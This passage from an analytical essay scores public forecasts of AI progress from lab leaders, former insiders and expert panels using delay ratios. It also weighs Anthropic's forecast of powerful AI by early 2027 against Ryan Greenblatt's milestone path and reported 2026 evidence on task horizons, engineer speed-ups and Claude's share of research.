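| Julian Schrittwieser (Anthropic), September 2025 | Models work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026 | METR's 50% time horizon | About 12 hours in February 2026 | 0.5 |
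| OpenAI, November 2025 | Very small discoveries in 2026, more significant ones from 2028 | New results that experts find important | Millennium problem solved in September 2026 | 0.4 |
| Dario Amodei, January 2026 | AI does most or all software engineering, start to finish, in 6 to 12 months | Share of whole projects that AI finishes unaided | Due in January 2027; not close | Open |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner (formerly OpenAI), June 2024 | AI revenue of $100 billion a year at one company by mid-2026 | Annualized revenue | About $65 billion at Anthropic in September 2026 | More than 1.1 |
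| Daniel Kokotajlo (formerly OpenAI) and colleagues, April 2025 | The measurable events in *AI 2027* up to mid-2026 | Dates on which each figure arrives | 70% to 90% of the predicted pace | 1.1 to 1.4 |
| Eric Schmidt (formerly Google), July 2025 | World-class AI mathematicians within a year | Solving problems that matter to mathematicians | September 2026 | 1.2 |

Several entries involve judgments that others could make differently. The entry for Altman's claim is the least certain. AI Forecast Ledger counts the claim as missed, and it is hard to show that agents have changed what companies produce outside the AI industry. Schrittwieser's ratio depends on a METR estimate whose lower bound is 5.3 hours, which is below eight hours.

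Zuckerberg's claim can't be scored until Meta publishes a figure comparable to Anthropic's. Meta's share is probably at least half, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both reporting around 80% by spring, but that guess isn't enough to count his forecast as correct.

The two early entries count against the common view that labs always promise too much. OpenAI expected only "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of significant ones in 2028 or later. "Pretty confident" is a stronger standard than more likely than not, so OpenAI's best single guess may have been earlier than 2028. Even so, OpenAI had no reason to forecast so modestly if it expected its models to solve a Millennium problem ten months later, as they did. Schrittwieser's forecast was closer to plain trend extrapolation. Starting from GPT-5's time horizon, the trend reaches eight hours in April 2026 if the horizon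 doubles every 135 days, and in late August if it doubles every seven months. Schrittwieser's forecast of mid-2026 falls between those dates.

On mathematics, the surveyed researchers' median forecast of 2054 has a delay ratio of about 0.06, OpenAI's forecast has 0.4, and Schmidt's has 1.2. The critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd, but it was two months too early.

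Some insiders push back their forecasts before the predicted date arrives. In 2025 Musk repeated that superintelligence might come that year and, if not, would come in 2026 "for sure". A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* noticed that Amodei said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in August 2023 that something like AGI was two to three years away, and was still saying two to three years 20 months later. The first window closed in August 2026 and the second runs from April 2027 to April 2028, so the revision implies a delay ratio of 1.6 to 1.8. The two forecasts may not describe the same thing, because in 2023 he was talking about a model that would seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation, which is a lower bar than the one he set later.

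In late 2025, lab leaders and expert panels made very different forecasts. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* compared LEAP's forecasts with Musk's and with Amodei's statement that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. A year later, neither group looks right. AI has not reached the level Amodei described, and LEAP's forecasts for mathematics and coding are far too low.

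### Former insiders: *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*

*AI 2027* has the fullest record of any scenario because its authors included dozens of checkable numbers and later graded themselves. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February 2026 that overall progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a delay ratio (one divided by the pace) of 1.5.

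Accuracy varied widely between the items in the average. The scenario predicted a top SWE-bench Verified score of 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score was 74.5%, and it was only about 81% at the end of the year. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, not in June as predicted, but its revenue exceeded the forecast, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion. According to Todd, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year by September 2026, while the scenario predicted $38 billion for the largest AI company.

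The grade also depends on choices the graders made after the fact. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the authors' April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. Averaging by category put progress at between 58% and 66% of the predicted pace, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred averaging by category, which makes their forecast look worse.

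In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the project raised the range to between 70% and 90%. Part of the rise came from faster progress, and part from dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench one that had done badly. The biggest miss was public concern about AI, which has barely moved in a regular survey. The project also admitted that the events of its mid-2026 chapter, in which China's government consolidates its AI companies, had not happened. The gap between Chinese and American models was about four months, close to the six the project had predicted.

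The forecasters estimate that research inside AI companies is also behind schedule, because they now think they overestimated how much AI was already speeding it up in early 2025. Their estimate of the speedup at the end of that year was only as high as their original estimate for its start.

Naam grades the scenario much more harshly. He compared its implied time horizons with data from real work and found them 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times as long as Google's, for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario with METR's benchmark, which it had set out to forecast. Both results can be right, because the scenario predicted the benchmark fairly well but also assumed that AI that did well on it could do researchers' work. Naam's data are evidence against that assumption.

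*AI 2027* describes the single most likely path, not its authors' central estimate. As Todd points out, the most likely path comes earlier than the median in this kind of forecast. When the team's model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, Lifland's own median was 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate. Scoring the scenario as the team's central estimate therefore makes their timelines look shorter than they were.

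Aschenbrenner's forecasts in *Situational Awareness* (2024) have been less accurate about business and competition than about model capabilities. No single company reached the $100 billion in revenue he forecast by mid-2026, although Todd puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic above that figure in July. He also expected freely downloadable models to fall behind as companies guarded their methods, but the best Chinese ones have stayed within a few months of the leaders. His central forecast, AGI by 2027, is still unresolved.

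### Why two scorers disagree

jessicata concluded in January 2026 that evaluated predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI. Todd's scoring in October found nearly everyone but the company leaders too slow, and his reading of a leader's "six months" as six to 18 amounts to a delay ratio between 1 and 3. There are at least three possible reasons for the disagreement: the scoring rule, the choice of claims and the date of scoring.

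Hit-or-miss scoring counts a forecast as wrong if the event comes late, but ignores how early it comes. A forecast that something will happen by 2030 scores as a hit if it happens in 2026, despite being four years off. AI Forecast Ledger scores forecasts this way. It lists misses for Amodei, Musk and Altman, the only company heads it scores. Its only hit is for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who won a bet with the researcher Paul Christiano that AI would take Olympiad gold by 2025.

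Eight of the 11 predictions about 2025 on jessicata's list were too optimistic, but three of those eight came true within a year of their deadlines. A model with public weights matched o3 one quarter late. Aidan McLau, another AI researcher, gave AI a 60% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2025, and it solved one nine months after that. The third was Amodei's prediction of 90%. A fourth arguably came true late as well. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, expected AI to gain the ability in 2025 to cause a disaster costing billions, and jessicata found no strong sign of it. But Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in its first weeks of use the following spring.

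The other four still look wrong, including Musk's and a prediction that the agent Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. So the scoring rule explains at most perhaps half of the disagreement over this list.

Which claims get scored matters at least as much. Of the 11 predictions, only Musk's and Amodei's came from the head of a company building leading models, and several came from pseudonymous accounts on X. jessicata warns of a selection effect, because people who make striking near-term predictions tend to be those who expect striking things. Todd mostly scored panels that had to answer every question, so a panelist who expected little progress still had to give a low number. On social media, such a person usually writes nothing.

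Listing predictions by deadline adds a second bias, because in any list only a few years old, overestimates of progress show up before underestimates. Musk's overestimate went on the record as soon as 2025 ended. OpenAI's statement about significant discoveries is on jessicata's list under 2028, so a scorer who works through the list year by year will not record until then that the company was too cautious.

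jessicata wrote before the events that surprised forecasters most, and Todd wrote after them. The AI Digest panel shows how much this timing matters. Its median forecast for FrontierMath was almost perfect at the end of 2025, but it would have looked far too slow if the survey had asked about the following September. The regrading of *AI 2027*, from 65% to somewhere between 70% and 90%, also suggests that timing matters.

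Acceleration also makes overly optimistic forecasts look more accurate. An insider might say an event will take 12 months when it would take 24 at the current pace. If progress doubles in speed after eight months, the remaining 16 months of work take eight, and the event arrives after 16 months. The delay ratio is then 1.3 instead of 2, even though the insider did not foresee the acceleration. Ratios from 2026 may therefore make company leaders look more accurate than they will in a period of steady progress.

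But acceleration can't explain why leaders did better than the panels, because both groups were forecasting the same questions over the same months. The panels had ratios as low as 0.06 on mathematics, much further from 1 than any leader's. That comparison favors the leaders in one way, since it uses the subjects on which AI advanced fastest. On jobs and economic growth, the panels were closer.

### How late insiders have been

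Leaving out predictions that are still open distorts the average. Suppose five events are each predicted to happen in 12 months, and someone checks after 18 months. Three of the events happened, after 6, 12 and 18 months, and the other two have not. For the three that happened, the ratio of actual to predicted time averages 1, which makes the forecasters look perfectly calibrated. But the other two will have ratios of at least 1.5, so the median of all five is 1.5.

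Eight of the 11 claims in the table have a number, and their median is a little over 1.2. The median will rise if the events Musk and Aschenbrenner predicted take much longer to happen. The midpoint of Todd's rule of six to 18 months is 1.7 on a ratio scale. The figures are consistent with a typical wait of 1.2 to 1.7 times the stated period, and eight claims are too few to narrow that range much further.

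The spread of the ratios is a bigger problem than their middle value. With ratios running from 0.4 to 3, an insider's "12 months" has meant anything from five months to three years. The ratios are roughly grouped by subject. They are lower for claims about what a model can do on a well-defined problem (0.5 for Schrittwieser, 0.4 for OpenAI and 1.2 for Schmidt) than for claims about work, companies or general intelligence (about 1.4 for Altman, more than 1.5 for Musk and 2.3 to 3 for Amodei). But each group has only three claims, and the grouping was made after the results were known, so the next dozen claims to fall due could easily break the pattern.

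## Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027

In its best-known forecast, Anthropic said in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI by early 2027. Eight months later, an outsider who relied on trend lines put the chance at 6% and listed dated milestones that would show whether Anthropic's forecast was on track. Most of those dates have passed, so forecasters can compare both views with events, although the forecast stays open until about the middle of 2027.

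### Three wordings

Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have predicted the arrival of powerful AI with very different degrees of confidence. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei wrote that it "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer. In its March 2025 submission to the White House's science office, Anthropic wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Its blog post about the submission said much more firmly, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and credited this to Amodei's essay, which contains no such statement.

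Ryan Greenblatt pointed out in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025) that Anthropic's "we expect" suggests a chance above 50%, while its "could" might mean 25%. Anthropic also stated flatly in the submission that powerful AI would arrive during the current US administration, which ends in January 2029. Greenblatt took that to mean perhaps an 80% chance by then, which is compatible with only a 25% chance by early 2027. He concluded that Anthropic probably meant a 50% chance by early 2027, and noted that Jack Clark had confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly this view.

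### Making the forecast testable

Amodei's essay describes powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch. It could do anything a person can do through a computer, more skillfully than the most capable humans. It would work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking questions when needed. Its developer could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

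That is a vivid description but a poor resolution criterion. It doesn't specify, for example, whether a task of several weeks means weeks of human work or weeks of the AI's own time. Greenblatt therefore asked what such a system could automate, and inferred three abilities:

- It could do virtually all AI research and development, at least as fast as human staff would.
- In most scientific fields, it could do virtually all the remote research work of any one company or laboratory.
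- It could do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough copies to take over perhaps a quarter of that work in the United States.

He would count the forecast as clearly wrong if AI obviously had none of these abilities by the start of July 2027, a generous reading of "early 2027". The first ability matters most, because a lab would try to automate its own research before anything else and its staff could easily tell whether the attempt had worked.

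Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, though he thought such systems plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten. His estimate already gave some weight to Amodei's and Anthropic's views, so a reader who raises it because Anthropic disagrees counts the company's claim twice.

### The milestones Greenblatt derived

Greenblatt knew of no predictions from Anthropic about the months before powerful AI, apart from Amodei's remarks about AI-written code, so he constructed his own. These are his guesses at what would have to happen for Anthropic's date to be right, and the company never endorsed them.

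Greenblatt based his trajectory on *AI 2027*, in which AI increasingly speeds up AI research, because he believed Amodei expected something similar. The scenario reaches a level he equated with powerful AI in September 2027. He judged that real progress in October 2025 had only reached the scenario's June 2025, which left 27 months of the scenario to fit into the 17 months before March 2027, so he compressed the remaining steps to about 60% of their original length.

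| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | Half of engineering tasks lasting about 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Most tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Most two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Most tasks lasting many months |
| December 2026 | Not needed | Virtually all research engineering |
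| February 2027 | Not needed | Virtually all AI research |
| March 2027 | Not needed | Powerful AI |

A threefold speed-up here means that AI help is worth as much to the company as having its engineers do everything, including design and meetings, three times as fast. The tasks are ordinary engineering jobs inside an AI company. Greenblatt assumed these were harder than METR's tasks, so he halved METR's time horizons to get horizons for company work.

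His own forecast had progress three to four times slower. He expected December 2026 to look like March 2026 in the table, with engineers sped up about 1.75 times and AI completing tasks of nearly a day. He got this by extending METR's long-run trend to a 16-hour horizon at the end of 2026, half of which is one working day. Anthropic's date required much faster growth. In the table, task length grows from one day to ten working days between March and June, doubling in less than a month.

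### Objections to the trend line

The strongest reason to expect progress faster than the trend was that AI might speed up its own development long before it could replace engineers. Greenblatt replied that engineers could become much faster without changing the overall pace by much, because AI progress also depends on compute and on people choosing what to try. He estimated that making engineers ten times as productive might speed up AI progress by only about 70%.

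Other people expected companies to work out in early 2026 how to scale up reinforcement learning properly, which he doubted. A third group thought time horizons would double ever faster. He accepted that this could happen eventually, but for Anthropic's date to hold, almost the full effect would have to arrive within the next two doublings, and he saw no reason for it to start exactly then. He thought algorithmic breakthroughs large enough to break the trend in automated software engineering happened roughly once a decade, and that the trend already reflected the smaller ones.

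He was more sympathetic to a looser argument. Eighteen months earlier AI could barely act as a software engineer, and by late 2025 it was decent at it, so another year or so might be enough. The time-horizon trend had also produced few checkable predictions. This persuaded him to widen his uncertainty, and he gave a 15% chance that AI would make engineers more than ten times as productive by the end of 2026.

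Even then, he thought powerful AI by early 2027 was less likely than not. METR compares models with good engineers, while automating a leading lab requires outperforming the best engineers on their hardest tasks. He also expected a long tail of hard-to-automate skills to delay full automation, and thought powerful AI might arrive one to four years after automated engineering.

### Both paths against 2026

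The next table compares the two paths with events up to December 5, 2026. For Greenblatt's own path, the speed-ups before December are interpolations between his figures of 1.3 for October 2025 and 1.75 for December 2026.

| Milestone | Path to Anthropic's date | Greenblatt's own path | What happened | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers' speed-up, spring | 1.8 times | About 1.5 | About 1.75 | Anthropic's date |
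| Engineers' speed-up, June | Almost 3 times | About 1.5 | Perhaps 2.5 | Anthropic's date, with doubts |
| Engineers' speed-up, autumn | 5 times | About 1.7 | Very roughly 2 to 4 | Unclear |
| Length of tasks inside the company, autumn | Many months | Nearly a day | About 20 hours | Trend |
| Huge software projects that are easy to check | October or November | After 2026 | Often possible by April | Anthropic's date |
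| Virtually all research engineering | December | Years later | Not yet | Trend |

Task length is the clearest case. Halving METR's November figure of about a work week, as Greenblatt does, gives 20 hours of company work. That is 2.5 times the task length he expected for December, so the trend he chose was too slow. But the path to Anthropic's date was too fast by a factor of 25, if "many months" means at least three, or about 500 working hours. Progress on OpenAI's own tasks looks slower still, since by October its agents finished fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks without help.

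The figures for engineers are much less certain, and the spring figure is Greenblatt's estimate. He wrote Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* in April 2026, after Anthropic published its staff poll on Claude Mythos Preview. He doubted the poll's fourfold median because Anthropic had not explained the question. Staff might have meant that their current tasks would take four times as long without AI, but people now do many low-value tasks only because AI makes them quick. His guess was that AI made employees about 1.55 times as fast overall and research engineers 1.75 times. He had forecast that engineers would reach that speed-up in December, and it was almost exactly what Anthropic's date required for March. He had no motive to exaggerate it, since it counted against his own forecast.

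Thomas Kwa of METR estimated a larger effect in the second quarter. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that contributors were merging eight times as much code as before AI. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model gives:

speed-up = (growth in code)^(share of time on coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The assumption about how easily extra code can substitute for other research work had little effect on Kwa's estimate, but code quality mattered more. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for this, and for AI helping least with the most important code, lowered the estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1, closer to Greenblatt's path. Kwa's overall guess was about 2.5, though some METR colleagues disagreed. That guess covers researchers' whole output, so the figure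 for engineering alone could be higher.

For the autumn there is only indirect evidence. The website Globaia, summarising METR's assessment of Anthropic, reports that AI was responsible for about 80% of the company's speed-up. If 80% of the extra pace came from AI, then AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. In April Greenblatt had estimated how a faster workforce translates into faster progress:

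AI progress = ⅔ × (staff speed-up)^0.55 + ⅓

The last third is progress from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. Working backwards from 1.8 gives a staff speed-up of about 4.2, and starting from METR's lower estimate of 1.4 gives about 2. The formula is also uncertain. Greenblatt considered exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and that range would change the 4.2 to anything from 3 to 14.

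The METR result weakens one of his replies from November 2025. He had argued that even tenfold faster engineers would speed up AI progress by only 70%. If AI made Anthropic's progress 80% faster by October, the feedback from AI to AI research arrived earlier than he had allowed for. The lower estimate would imply that progress was only about 30% faster, which does not contradict his argument.

Greenblatt was most clearly wrong about large software projects. In his scenario for meeting Anthropic's date, AI would rebuild something like the Rust compiler (the program that turns Rust code into a form computers can run) in October or November 2026. By April, as he reported in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Claude had written a C compiler almost entirely alone. In his tests on two projects that would take people 3 to 30 years, AI completed 3 to 12 months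 of useful work on each, though the code quality was low.

AI can do much longer tasks when it can write tests, run them and keep fixing its mistakes until the tests pass. Greenblatt had expected time horizons on such tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they turned out to be around 20 times as long. Little of a lab's research is this easy to check, though. When he gave AI a hard research problem, it made only a few days' to just over a week's progress, mostly because it chose poor ideas and spent its time tweaking them.

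### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The figure comes from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how well people oversee AI agents and how the company allocates its compute. Trade press coverage put "leads" in quotation marks, as in Campbell's (2026) *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

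Neither path included a forecast of this share, so it can't show which was closer. But it is the number most directly relevant to whether AI will soon do virtually all of a lab's research. The share rose from 1% to 26% in six months. If it kept rising at the same rate on a log-odds scale, it would reach 90% around early February 2027, the month in which Greenblatt's reconstruction had AI research become fully automatic.

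That match is weak evidence because the line has only two points, and the first is just an upper limit. The share of Anthropic's code written by AI rose far more slowly once it was substantial. If Claude's share of research grew at the pace the code share did between 50% and 80%, it would reach 90% only around the end of 2027. Anthropic's own models also produced the ratings behind the estimate, and they may set too low a bar for what counts as leading. The company has said it will bring in independent evaluators to monitor figures like this one.

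Supervised work is also some way from automation. According to Globaia, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test of research judgment at difficult points in real projects, in which Claude's choice of next step held up against the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Claude's judgment is improving, but more slowly than the share of work it leads is growing.

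### How both sides moved

Greenblatt wrote in advance that he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to about 15% if engineers were three times as fast by June 2026 and AI usually completed multi-week tasks. The first condition may nearly have been met, but the second was not. If progress was faster than he expected but slower than Anthropic's date required, he planned to shorten his timeline and thought Anthropic should probably lengthen its own.

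Events have roughly followed that last case, and he did shorten his timeline. In April 2026 he raised his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%. But his median date for when a lab would rather lose all its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020 was still early 2031. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median for a fully automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Both forecasters moved towards Anthropic's early 2027 date, but their medians were still well after it.

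Amodei's dates have moved later. Semafor reported that in a January 2026 essay he argued that powerful AI could be two years away. SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted the same essay as calling it "very likely" that the critical period for building it would fall within the next several years. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws, the observed regularities by which models improve with more compute, continued "for only a year or two longer". That means between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so the 2025 blog post's date of early 2027 is now slightly before the start of his range.

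Early 2027 is about 25 months after March 2025, and the June 2026 range is 27 to 39 months after March 2025. Amodei's revision therefore implies a delay ratio between 1.1 and 1.6, similar to the typical lateness of other insider claims.

### Control, disclosure and information

Anthropic had more influence over some milestones than others. It could give its engineers early access to the best models and large budgets to use them, and engineers' speed came closest to the path required for powerful AI by early 2027. It could not decide how long a task Claude would be able to complete, and the forecast did much worse on that milestone. This explanation may be too neat, because the speed-ups are also the most loosely measured figures.

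Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that developers must slow the improvement of their models. Anthropic added that it would expect its published measurements to shift if labs coordinated a slowdown. A joint slowdown could make the forecast fail even if Anthropic had judged the technology correctly. A pause by Anthropic alone might not make it fail, since the forecast never specified who would build powerful AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei describes a world in which a sizable number of developers can build it.

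Anthropic had reasons to sound confident in March 2025, when it was asking the government for chip controls and new power supplies. Yet its wording was more careful in the submission than on its blog. This is consistent with people choosing their words more carefully where a false statement has worse consequences, but a hurried summary by whoever wrote the blog post would explain the difference equally well.

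Anthropic's incentives have since changed. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues against letting AI companies regulate themselves and notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while claiming a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf also thinks Anthropic is winning the race, and a leader has less to lose from a slowdown that applies to everyone. Even so, calling for a slowdown is an unusual way to attract investors, so Amodei's report of faster progress deserves a little more trust than a sales pitch would.

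Private information probably did little to improve the original forecast. In March 2025 the forecast date was about two years away, and a lead of 2.5 months removes only about 5% of the error over that span. Greenblatt also knew of nobody at Anthropic except Amodei and Clark who expected powerful AI so soon, although he thought many others there expected it only somewhat later. If an unpublished result had clearly pointed to early 2027, more of the staff who could see it would presumably have agreed.

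By 2026 insiders had information about the rate of progress that outsiders lacked, and Anthropic's formal statements were restrained. In April the company said AI had sped up its overall progress by well short of a doubling, and in August it still reported less than a doubling. These statements don't rule out the path to Anthropic's date, because under Greenblatt's formula even a fivefold staff speed-up would make AI progress slightly less than twice as fast.

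### What remains open until July 2027

Less than seven months remain before Greenblatt's deadline. For powerful AI to arrive by then, AI would have to go from leading about a quarter of one lab's research under supervision to doing virtually all of it alone, and then do the same in most other fields. This is not impossible, since METR saw no bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's acceleration. But the two most important milestones along the way, months-long tasks by September and automated engineering by December, have not been reached.

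Disagreement over the definition of powerful AI could also delay a verdict on the forecast. AI already proves unsolved theorems, one of Amodei's examples, but it falls well short of the best people at many other kinds of computer work, so someone could argue either way. A company might also reach the threshold with a model it hasn't released. Outsiders would then learn of it late, although Greenblatt expects strong public evidence soon afterwards.

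The result will be more informative if Anthropic turns out to be right. If powerful AI arrives on time, a forecaster who gave it a 50% chance will have assigned it about eight times the probability Greenblatt did, at 6%. If it doesn't, Greenblatt will have assigned 94% to that outcome and Anthropic 50%, a ratio of only 1.9. If the submission's weaker wording is read as a 25% chance, that ratio falls to about 1.25, and a failed forecast would be hardly any evidence against Anthropic's judgment.
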